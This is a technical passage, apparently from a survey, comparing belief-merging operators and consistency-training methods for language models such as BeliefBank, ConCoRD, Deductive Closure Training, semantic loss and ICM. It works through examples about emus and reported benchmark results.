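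The three emu beliefs from the first section show what happens when each comes from one document. With Hamming distance, three worlds have a total of 1: emus are flying birds, flightless birds, or flightless animals that are not birds. Merging therefore leaves a three-way tie. If ten documents state that emus are birds, eight state that they cannot fly and only three state that if they are birds they can fly, the totals are:

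| World | Documents it contradicts | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Emus are flightless birds | 3 | 3 |
| Emus are flying birds | 8 | 8 |
| Emus are flightless and not birds | 10 | 10 |
| Emus can fly and are not birds | 18 | 18 |

Merging rejects the false conditional because it has the least support, regardless of when it arrived. But if a developer made that conditional the integrity constraint, merging would rule out the truth, that emus are flightless birds, and the model would conclude that emus are flying birds. Further documents describing emus as flightless would not correct this. With more than ten of them, the model would instead conclude that emus are flightless and not birds.

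### Majority and arbitration

The nine postulates do not settle how much the number of sources should matter. A majority operator satisfies a further condition, in which E₂ⁿ is the profile E₂ repeated n times:

for some n, Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊨ Δμ(E₂)

With a majority operator, a group's view prevails if enough sources share it. Every operator that adds distances is a majority operator. An arbitration operator is meant to keep the result from being too far from any one source. If one source ranks world u above v, another ranks u above w, and the two together rank v and w equally, then under arbitration the two together must rank u above both. Leximax operators have this property.

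The two kinds of operator can reach different conclusions from the same answers. Imagine that a developer asks a model five times whether emus are birds, whether they live in Australia and whether they lay green eggs, letting chance vary the answers. Four of these samples rate all three statements true and one rates all three false. With Hamming distance and no integrity constraint, the scores are:

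| Statements true in the world | Distance from each "all true" sample | Distance from the "all false" sample | Sum | Leximax list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 3 | 3 | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 6 | (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| One | 2 | 1 | 9 | (2, 2, 2, 2, 1) |
| None | 3 | 0 | 12 | (3, 3, 3, 3, 0) |

Sum selects "all true", which has a total of 3, against 6 for any world with two true statements. Leximax selects the worlds with exactly two true statements, because their list, (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), begins with a smaller number than the list for "all true", (3, 0, 0, 0, 0). No sample reported any of these worlds. The model would end up believing that exactly one of the three statements is false, without any belief about which one, although all three are true. Adding any number of samples that rate everything true would not help, because the list for "all true" would still begin with 3.

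Leximax also discards a point on which all five samples agree, that the three statements are either all true or all false. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe disjunctive operators, which avoid this by choosing only among worlds that at least one source allows, if any of these satisfy the constraint. Their example is doctors who recommend different treatments for a patient, where choosing one treatment is better than mixing them. The drastic distance also removes the problem here, because it puts every mixed world at distance 1 from all five samples. With that distance, sum and leximax always agree, and here both choose "all true".

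Arbitration is easier to defend when sources express wishes. In another of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's examples, four co-owners of a block of flats consider a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, and building two or more would raise the rent. Two owners want all three, one wants nothing built and no rent increase, and one wants the court and the car park without an increase. Adding distances leads to building everything and raising the rent, while leximax leads to building only the court or only the car park. This compromise spreads the owners' disappointment more evenly, but factual questions involve no such disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives this as a reason to concentrate on majority methods when the aim is a correct answer.

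An intermediate conclusion can still make sense for some factual questions. In the encyclopedia's example, one financial expert predicts that four shares will all rise and another predicts that all will fall. Merging with leximax gives the result that exactly two will rise, without specifying which, and the encyclopedia describes this as reasonable if the experts are equally reliable. Adding distances would leave all sixteen possibilities open. But if the four companies always prospered or failed together, the leximax result would be impossible. Developers can exclude it with an integrity constraint if they know about the connection.

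### When consistent sources produce a contradictory majority

Voting on each statement can fail, as the discursive dilemma shows. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract prohibited a certain action and the defendant took it.

| | The contract prohibited the action | The defendant took the action | The defendant is liable |
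|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the law, but the majority verdicts break it. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, applied merging to such cases, with the law as the integrity constraint. The numbers below are Hamming distances from the three judges' views, and each triple gives the verdicts in the same order as the columns above, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

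| Verdicts | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum | Allowed by the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The set of majority verdicts is closest to the judges' views, but it is contradictory and the law excludes it. The three judges' own views then tie for closest, so merging prevents the contradiction but doesn't decide whether the defendant is liable. A court that needed a verdict would have to add a rule for breaking ties.

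With other numbers of judges, merging can give a definite answer. *Merging Judgments and the Problem of Truth-Tracking* (Pigozzi and Hartmann, 2006) gives an example with seven people, of whom three accept all three statements, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. Accepting all three has the lowest total distance, 8, and the next lowest is 10. The third statement is therefore accepted, although four of the seven people rejected it.

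Merging can do this because it gives up independence, the condition that the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the individual verdicts on that statement. Theorists have proved that, when statements are sufficiently connected, any rule that keeps independence and meets a few other mild conditions always copies a single judge. Independence is also questionable in itself because evidence about whether emus are birds can bear on whether they can fly.

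The emu beliefs have the same structure as the judges' case. Suppose one sample from a model describes emus as flying birds, another as flightless birds, and a third as flightless animals that are not birds. Each sample is consistent. But two of the three imply that emus are birds, two imply that if emus are birds they can fly, and two imply that emus cannot fly. Voting on each statement therefore reproduces the original contradiction.

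The merged result then depends on which statements the developer counts when measuring Hamming distance:

| Statements counted | Merged result |
|---|---|
| "Emus are birds", "emus can fly" and the conditional | A tie between the three samples |
| "Emus are birds" and "emus can fly" | Emus are flightless birds |
| "Emus are birds" and the conditional | Emus are flying birds |

IC3 does not prevent this, because it makes the result independent of how the sources phrase their beliefs in a given vocabulary, and here the developer has changed the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection by Duddy and Piggins, who argue that Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. If two judges disagree about whether the defendant took the action, and therefore about liability, they have only one disagreement. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number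 of logically coherent changes that turn one set of verdicts into the other. In the case of the three judges, this measure breaks the tie in favour of liability.

### When nobody knows which sources are reliable

Adding distances without weights treats all sources as equally reliable. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, points out that this is a substantive assumption, and that not knowing which source is better does not justify it. In his example, two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are, on a scale from 0 to 3:

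| Scenario | First source | Second source | Total if equally reliable | Total if the first counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who knows that the first source is twice as reliable cannot choose between B and C, but a person who knows nothing about reliability and assumes the sources are equal concludes B. The person with less information reaches the more definite conclusion, which Liberatore considers a sign that assuming equal reliability is unjustified.

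Liberatore proposes giving each source every possible positive weight and accepting only what holds under all of them. With the drastic distance, this means finding the largest sets of source statements that are consistent with each other and with the constraint, and accepting only what follows from every set. For the three emu beliefs, each pair is one of these sets, so the model would conclude only that emus are birds or cannot fly. A less cautious assumption is that one source is far more reliable than the others but nobody knows which. Liberatore shows that this leads to a disjunctive operator without an integrity constraint.

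In the five-sample case, the assumptions have these consequences:

| Assumption about the samples | Distance | Merged belief |
|---|---|---|
| All are equally reliable | Hamming | All three statements are true |
| One is far more reliable, but it could be any of them | Hamming | The statements are all true or all false |
| Any weights are possible | Drastic | The statements are all true or all false |
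| Any weights are possible | Hamming | None |

The last row is empty because the dissenting sample might weigh exactly as much as the other four together. In that case every world has the same total distance, so merging rules out none of them.

Merging under all possible weights violates IC8. Suppose three worlds have distances of (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3) from two sources. The middle world never wins, because it beats the first world only if the first source weighs at least twice as much as the second, and it beats the last world only if the reverse is true. But if a stricter constraint removes the first world, the middle world wins under some weights, even though the last world, which was already a winner under some weights, is still available.

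Majority also fails, and Liberatore thinks it should, because one source that denies a claim may deserve more trust than all the sources that repeat it, however many there are. He lists popular but false beliefs, such as that Napoleon was short. But a training method this cautious would leave a belief unresolved whenever even one document disagreed. Majority holds again if there is a limit on how much the weights can differ. In the five-sample case, the four agreeing samples always outweigh the fifth if no sample is four or more times as reliable as another.

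### What counts as a source in a language model

Merging theory doesn't specify what counts as a source, and a language model has several candidates. Training documents fit the original idea best. If each document counts as one source, a claim gains weight every time another website copies it. Developers could instead group the copies and give each group a single weight. Liberatore studies sources that make several claims, each carrying the weight of its source. Suppose one source asserts x, y and z, another denies x and y, and a third denies x and z. No choice of weights leads to accepting x while rejecting both y and z, because if the first source outweighs the other two combined on x, it also outweighs the one that denies y and the one that denies z.

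Merging documents requires knowing what each one states, and the finished model contains no such record. Samples are much easier to obtain, but they lose some of the information in the documents. In an example adapted from Everaere and colleagues, two documents each state that emus are native to Australia or New Guinea, and a third states that if emus are native to New Guinea, they are also native to Australia. Together these imply that emus are native to Australia. If a developer asked what each document alone implies about Australia, the answer would be "undetermined" all three times, and no method of combining those answers could recover the conclusion.

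Samples all come from the same weights, so treating them as equally reliable is easier to defend. They also share the model's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. For a single yes-or-no question, adding distances over many samples selects the answer the model gives more often, so merging is useful only when there are several connected statements. Arbitration is a poor fit for samples because drawing more of them increases the chance of a strange one, and a single strange sample can change a leximax result.

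A sample may also contradict itself, for instance by containing all three emu beliefs. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe operators that handle this by measuring a world's distance from each statement separately, combining those distances within each source, and then combining the results across sources. Computation is another obstacle, because the number of possible worlds doubles with each additional statement, and fifty statements allow more than a quadrillion. The average-voter rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids searching them all by considering only the answer sets the sources gave and choosing the one with the smallest total distance from all of them. In the five-sample case it chooses "all true".

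A developer could also treat different wordings of the same question as separate sources. Wording should not affect the answer, so if the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. But the choice of wordings also determines how much weight each answer gets. If nine wordings are nearly identical and one is unusual, a majority vote will favor the answer to the nine, even if they all mislead the model in the same way. Counting near-identical wordings as one source reduces this effect, though someone still has to decide which wordings are similar enough to group.

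If each language is treated as one source, a language with little training text counts as much as English. That could protect knowledge recorded mainly in a smaller language, but it could let several poorly supported answers outvote a well-supported one. Languages are also unlikely to be equally reliable. Japanese answers may be better than English ones about a Japanese town but worse about an Australian bird, much as Liberatore's databases differ in reliability because they cover different subjects. A developer could instead weight each language separately for each subject, but would need some evidence of how accurate it is on that subject.

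## Letting the model's own confidences decide, then training on the result

Merging does not settle how much weight each source deserves. One option is to use the probabilities a language model already gives for every belief as weights, as many machine-learning methods do.

The best argument for this approach is that language models judge how statements relate to each other better than they judge whether each statement is true. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died. The same model may answer correctly after reading that Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977, and may recognise that these dates contradict the claim that he lived in the twenty-first century. If a model can work out consequences when prompted, developers can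 use that ability to correct its beliefs without collecting new facts.

Relations can correct even a belief that the model holds firmly. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.8 to "a pine is a vertebrate" and 0.7 each to "a pine is a tree" and "a pine has needles", and that it knows no vertebrate is a tree or has needles. If the credences are independent, the best consistent answers with and without the false belief score as follows:

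- A pine is a vertebrate, is not a tree and has no needles: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072
- A pine is a tree with needles and is not a vertebrate: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098

The false belief has the highest credence of the three, but the method rejects it because it conflicts with both of the others. This works as long as most of the model's beliefs are true and the false ones do not support one another.

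### From hand-written rules to rules the model supplies

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored the answers of the question-answering model Macaw in a separate memory and corrected them there with a weighted MaxSAT solver. This solver takes logical statements, each with a penalty for making it false, and looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" with the lowest total penalty. If Macaw answers that a poodle is a dog with a confidence of 0.9, that statement gets a penalty of 0.9. The rule that dogs have tails is another statement, which might have a penalty of 0.8. The solver can therefore break a rule or overturn an answer, whichever adds less to the total penalty.

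A model's confidence and a rule's penalty aren't on the same scale, so the researchers multiplied all the confidences by a number, λ, which they tuned on facts kept out of the test. A larger λ gives the model's answers more weight relative to the rules.

The researchers tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. The solver raised the model's F1 from 0.69 to 0.86. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model accepts false statements or rejects true ones. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy, rose from 0.73 to 0.96. Some of the gain in F1 comes from the design of the test. The researchers labelled some statements by hand and inferred the rest of the labels from the same rules the solver used, so answers that fit the rules were likely to match the labels.

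Macaw's errors also suited the method because most were false statements that it accepted, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules that make two categories mutually exclusive remove many of these errors. For example, Macaw accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, such as the one linking it to "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

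Adding up penalties in this way can also replace a true belief with a false one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked these features to being a cat, and their combined penalties outweighed both the model's answer and a strong rule against a rat being a cat.

BeliefBank's rules were collected by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, which replaces those rules with the output of a second model, trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives "Tbilisi" as its most likely answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The relation model detects the contradiction, and the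 solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to "Kabul", the second most likely answer.

ConCoRD multiplies together one factor for each answer and one for each link. An answer with probability p contributes p ÷ (1 − p) if the solver keeps it and 1 if not. A link with probability q contributes 1 if it holds and 1 − q if the solver breaks it. ConCoRD raises the answer factors to the power β and the link factors to the power 1 − β, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between answers and links.

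The choice of β can decide what the system believes about emus. If the model gives 0.9 to "emus are birds" and 0.8 to "emus cannot fly", and the relation model gives 0.7 to the link from being a bird to flying, the two best repairs score:

| β | Break the link: emus are flightless birds | Keep the link: emus are flying birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

The result changes at a β of about 0.46. Mitchell and colleagues used validation data to tune both β and a threshold below which ConCoRD ignores a link, and found that the best values differed from task to task.

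On the BeliefBank statements, ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw's smaller version from 0.83 to 0.91 and its consistency from 0.84 to 0.92. With the hand-collected rules instead of the estimated links, F1 reached only 0.86, although consistency was slightly higher, at 0.93. When a belief has many consequences and the model wrongly denies a few of them, the solver may reject the belief itself, even if the model accepts most of the other consequences. Mitchell and colleagues addressed this by adding a factor that favours keeping a belief together with its consequences, which improved the results.

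REFLEX, a system introduced in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), goes further and takes both the rules and additional beliefs from the model. It prompts the model to explain why each possible answer to a question might be true, then to explain those explanations, and so on to a fixed depth. It also prompts the model to say whether it believes each statement and each inference it has produced. The resulting network, called a belief graph, averages more than 350 statements per question.

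A solver then finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, and REFLEX discards every rule that conflicts with the updated beliefs. In one example, the model believes that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and it is more confident about spiders. Its explanation for spiders depends on the claims that spiders are rodents and that rodents give live birth. The graph also contains the belief that spiders do not give live birth. After the repair, only the answer about giraffes remains.

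| Test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.87 | 0.96 | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 0.88 | 0.96 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 0.86 | 0.97 | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose on all three question sets, while accuracy hardly changed. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX answered wrongly. In about 30% of them, the graph was missing a needed rule. In another 30%, the solver kept a false belief that the model held confidently, or rejected a true belief because of one. For example, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the model's correct answer about deltas to a wrong one. Bad rules caused about 10% of the errors. One such rule led to the conclusion that some people do not mind going without breathing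 for an hour, because breathing is a kind of movement and some people do not mind keeping still.

### Deductive Closure Training

All three systems correct the answers and leave the model as it was. Deductive Closure Training, or DCT, puts the corrected beliefs into the model's weights. Akyürek and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Seeds.** The developer starts from a set of statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
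2. **Related statements.** For each seed s, the model writes a set of implications, I, and a set of statements that contradict the seed, C. Together with the seed they form the set R = I ∪ C ∪ {s}.
3. **Scoring.** The model gives each statement r_j a probability of being true, normalised over "true" and "false". If T assigns a value t_j (1 for true, 0 for false) to every statement, its score is the product p(T | R) = ∏ p(t_j | r_j).
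4. **Choice.** A function c(T) equals 1 if T respects every implication and contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The method selects T* = argmax c(T) × p(T | R), the most probable consistent assignment.
5. **Training.** The developer fine-tunes the model on the statements marked true, by maximising Σ t_j log p(r_j). For fact-checking, a statement marked false also becomes training material, in the form of a question with the answer "false".

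A seed, one implication and one contradiction can be labeled true or false in eight ways, five of which are consistent. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false. If the seed is false, each of the other two can be true or false, since false statements can have true consequences. The choice step can reject a seed that the model wrote, but the developer fixes a seed from a trusted source as true.

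Akyürek and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-7B and tested it on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. No one supplied correct labels for training. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting with a few examples, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds that the model considers likely | 80.0% |
| Training on generated statements without the consistency step | 77.5% |
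| Full method | 83.5% |
| Full method, with the model double-checking each link | 83.7% |

Skipping the consistency step lowers the score by six points, which is the clearest evidence that choosing a consistent assignment helps. But training on the seeds alone gives more than two thirds of the improvement over prompting, and those runs varied by several points. The full method reduced how often the model accepted both of two similar claims when only one was true, from 34.4% of pairs to 19.2%. Training on the seeds alone reduced it to 20.4%, so the implications and contradictions added little on this test.

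The researchers also built training statements around the unlabelled test claims. Using the same logic to correct the answers without training gave 77.7% accuracy. Training on related claims that the model wrote gave 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, but double-checking the links raised it to 85.5%.

Double-checking can matter so much because some of the links the model generates are invalid. When the researchers inspected 100 generated implications and contradictions, 74 were valid. After double-checking, 33 remained, of which 27 were valid. In another experiment, the model learned the invented fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and inferred that he was born in Finland. A model may be better at judging relations it is shown than at producing them.

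Akyürek and colleagues prove that training of this kind helps under two assumptions. Take a question q that the model generates from an earlier question and answer, the seed:

1. Whatever the seed question was, the probability that its answer was correct is at least some number p*.
2. On average, showing the model a correct seed answer multiplies its probability of answering q correctly by at least 1 ÷ p*.

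If seeds are correct at least 80% of the time, for example, a correct seed must raise the probability of a right answer by a factor of 1.25. A model that answers q correctly with probability 0.60 would need to reach 0.75 with a correct seed. After training, the probability is at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the model does no worse than before, and any larger effect of the seed produces a gain. If seeds are correct only half the time, a correct seed must double the probability, which is impossible for any question the model already answers correctly more than half the time.

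The proof covers a simplified method with one implication per seed and no consistency check. It therefore explains why training on a model's own inferences can improve accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the full method rejects the right belief when beliefs conflict.

### Emus under a hard rule and a soft rule

DCT treats links between statements as hard rules, which it never breaks. BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX mostly use soft rules, which a solver can break by accepting a penalty. This choice strongly affects the result for the emu beliefs. The model gives a credence of 0.9 to the seed, "emus are birds", and 0.2 to the implication it generated, "emus can fly". The link between them has a credence of 0.7.

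| Assignment | Score with a hard rule | Score with a soft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emus are birds and cannot fly | Excluded | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 |
| Emus are birds and can fly | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| Emus are not birds and cannot fly | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| Emus are not birds and can fly | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014 |

With a hard rule, "birds and can fly" scores 0.18 and the next-best option scores 0.08, so the developer trains the model on a falsehood that the model had correctly rejected. With a soft rule, dropping the conditional wins by 0.216 to 0.126, and the model keeps both true beliefs. Double-checking would also prevent the error if it removed links with a credence of 0.7, because the remaining beliefs would not conflict.

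When a single belief has to go, choosing the highest product means dropping the belief with the lowest credence. A soft rule therefore keeps the two true beliefs only if the model assigns the conditional a lower credence than either of them.

The two versions correspond to the two theories in the preceding sections. The hard version picks the most probable world that satisfies the rule. This is an AGM revision in which the rule always comes last, so it gives the same result as the earlier example where the model learned the conditional after the other two beliefs. The soft version is a merging operator that adds weighted distances. It treats each belief as a source, and overriding a belief with credence c adds log(c ÷ (1 − c)) to the total.

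### Building consistency into the training objective

DCT first chooses the beliefs and then trains on them. A developer can instead change the quantity that training maximises. Pres and colleagues set out general objectives for this, using a function φ that equals 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it is not. In the formulas, θ stands for the model's weights, L(θ) for how well the model meets its ordinary training goal, and E[φ] for the average of φ over the model's answers:

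- Hard constraint: maximise L(θ), subject to E[φ] = 0
- Soft penalty: maximise L(θ) + λ E[φ]

The hard constraint allows only models that never contradict themselves on the questions it covers. Under the soft penalty, a model that contradicts itself in 10% of cases is penalized by 0.1 × λ, and training leaves the contradictions in place if removing them would worsen the rest of the objective by more than that. A third objective moves the model towards the nearest consistent distribution over answers, and Pres and colleagues compare DCT to one round of this process.

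None of this specifies which belief the model should give up. A model that believes emus can fly and a model that denies that emus are birds both satisfy the rule, so φ equals 0 for both, and the choice between them depends on L. If L measures fit to training examples, the model is likely to keep the answer with more support in those examples. If L measures closeness to the original model, training favours the repair that changes the model's behaviour least.

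Pres and colleagues warn against using φ alone, because a model can avoid contradictions by giving overcautious answers that commit it to nothing. They acknowledge that demanding consistency may reduce performance on tasks that benefit from flexibility. Demanding consistency may also affect how a model treats users.

Calanzone and colleagues put logical rules directly into the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Their semantic loss takes every assignment of truth values that satisfies a rule, adds up the probabilities the model gives to these assignments, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum:

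loss = −log Σ p(z), summed over every assignment z that satisfies the rule

The rule that emus can fly if they are birds excludes only "birds and cannot fly", so the sum is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. Training increases the sum by making "emus can fly" more probable and "emus are birds" less probable at the same time. If training could adjust the log-odds of each belief separately, the first would initially move twice as fast as the second, because the ratio of their speeds is the probability of flying divided by the probability of not being a bird (0.2 ÷ 0.1). The gap widens as training continues, so if nothing opposes it, the loss leads to a model that believes emus are birds that can fly.

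Calanzone and colleagues rely less on the model's confidences than this example suggests, because they also use a database of facts. If the database lists "an albatross is a bird" as true, and the rule is that an albatross can fly if it is a bird, then "an albatross can fly" must also be true. The model learns both statements, whatever it believed before. The method assumes that the rules are correct, and the researchers warn that wrong rules can make the model less consistent and less fluent.

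The results depended strongly on which rules the training included. Llama-2-7B trained only on implications scored 0.98 for facts and 0.99 for respecting implications among its own beliefs, but its negation consistency fell from 0.34 to 0.01. Training on implications and negations together gave 0.75 for facts, 0.76 for implications and 0.82 for negation. Averaged over all the measures of fact and consistency, the model trained on both scored 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the much larger 70B version without this training.

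In the paper's comparison on the BeliefBank statements, Macaw trained with the same loss reached an F1 of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.99, while ConCoRD reached 0.91 on both. The trained model needed no solver and finished the test in about two thirds of the time ConCoRD took.

Later work suggests that a semantic loss helps on only some tasks. In one set of comparisons in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), adding it changed the average F1 by at most about 0.02. The gains were concentrated in heavily constrained tasks such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. One proposed explanation is that ordinary training on correct labels already makes forbidden combinations improbable. A survey by Cheng and colleagues describes another approach, which fine-tunes models to check complex claims against context from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) so that their verdicts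 on "and", "or" and "if" statements agree.

### Looking for answers that predict one another

The methods so far score each belief separately and use rules to connect them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let the model judge how well its answers fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, gives a set of true/false labels D the score:

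U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the others as examples, and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden labels. I(D) counts the contradictions between pairs of labels, such as when two different answers to the same maths problem are both labelled correct, or when response A is labelled better than B and B better than A. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

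No computer can try every possible labelling of a large set, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two clashing examples and choose the pair with the highest score.
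4. Keep the change if the score rises. Otherwise keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search continues.

Step 3, the repair rule, changes the label that fits worst with the remaining labels, even if the model was confident of it when it saw the question alone. Wen and colleagues added this explicit repair because the penalty I(D) did not remove enough contradictions by itself.

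They then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels. The table compares the results with those from training on correct labels or, for helpfulness, ordinary human labels. The last column shows contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that searches inside the model for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
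| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

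Logical consistency contributes less to these results than mutual predictability. When the researchers removed the pairwise rules, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately. But on the helpfulness task, the search then almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The rules also check only two statements at a time, so they would miss the contradiction among the three emu beliefs, no two of which conflict. Only mutual predictability could count against those beliefs.

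Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why fitting answers together can improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which the model computes one answer at a time:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

More probable sets of answers have shorter descriptions. A set with probability 1/8 takes three bits to describe, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Maximising coherence therefore favours the answers that are simplest to describe under the model's probabilities. Statisticians have long penalised complexity in this way to prevent a model from fitting a few examples too closely. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among such penalties, the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy comes from using the probabilities closest to the process that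 generates the correct answers. A pretrained language model is the best practical approximation to that process. ICM optimises a closely related quantity, which measures how strongly the answers support one another.

The theorem assumes that the developer also has some correct labels. The corresponding result for training without any correct labels is a conjecture. The theory also requires the total to be the same regardless of the order of the answers. This holds for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but only approximately for a language model reading examples in a prompt.

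Labels can be coherent without being about truth. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on political statements that could be sorted by accuracy or political leaning. Most of the methods sorted by leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. One of the methods was a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar quality in earlier work. Combining methods, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

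### Comparison with AGM and merging

| Approach | Priority of new input | Minimal change | Treatment of rules | Independence of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | The new sentence always wins. | Gives up the less entrenched beliefs. | A rule is a belief like any other and can go. | Yes, for logically equivalent sentences. |
| Belief merging | None, unless the new sentence is an integrity constraint. | Stays as close as possible to the sources. | Integrity constraints never give way, but rules from sources can. | Yes, within a fixed vocabulary. |
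| BeliefBank, ConCoRD, REFLEX | None in the solver. | Finds the lowest total penalty. | Most rules can break at a price. | No. |
| Deductive Closure Training | None for the model's own seeds, but trusted seeds always win. | Chooses the most probable consistent assignment. | Links never break, though double-checking can remove them first. | No. |
| Semantic loss | Facts from the database win. | Only if the developer adds a term for it. | Training pushes violations towards zero. | Yes for rules, no for the statements in them. |
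| ICM | None. Later steps can change earlier labels. | No. The labels may end up far from the model's first answers. | The developer supplies rules for pairs. | No. |

The largest difference from the logical theories is that these methods depend on wording. AGM and merging work with the content of a sentence, while these methods work with the probability a model gives to particular words. The semantic loss avoids this dependence for rules, because equivalent formulas allow the same assignments and so produce the same loss. Calanzone and colleagues point out that penalties derived from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree, can give different losses for equivalent formulas.

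Stating a belief twice in different words can also change which repair a method chooses. Suppose the model states the conditional about emus as both "if emus are birds, emus can fly" and "emus can fly if they are birds", and gives each version a credence of 0.7. A soft-rule method that counts them separately now gives "emus are birds that can't fly" a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.065 and "emus are birds that can fly" a score of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.088. It therefore selects the false belief that emus can fly, although the model has learned nothing new. Developers can reduce this problem by merging statements that imply each other, if the model recognises them as equivalent.

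Choosing only the highest-scoring assignment also discards information about how close the others were. With a single soft rule, the scores of the four emu assignments total 0.412, and the highest, 0.216, is only 52% of that. Training on that assignment still treats "emus cannot fly" as true, just as it would if the assignment had 99% of the total. Akyürek and colleagues mention a possible variant of DCT that would calculate a probability for each statement instead of labeling it true or false.

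## Adjusting degrees of belief as a Bayesian would

Bayesian epistemology is the theory of how rational degrees of belief, or credences, fit together and change. It keeps the probabilities that true-or-false labels discard. A Bayesian reasoner has a credence in every statement under consideration and adjusts these credences by a fixed rule when evidence arrives.

For a Bayesian, a contradiction is a set of degrees of belief that violates the rules of probability. This definition suits language models, which already produce probabilities, and it allows some contradictions to be worse than others. Hase and colleagues treat Bayesian epistemology as the gold standard for belief revision, partly because theories like AGM handle only full belief.

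### Coherent credences

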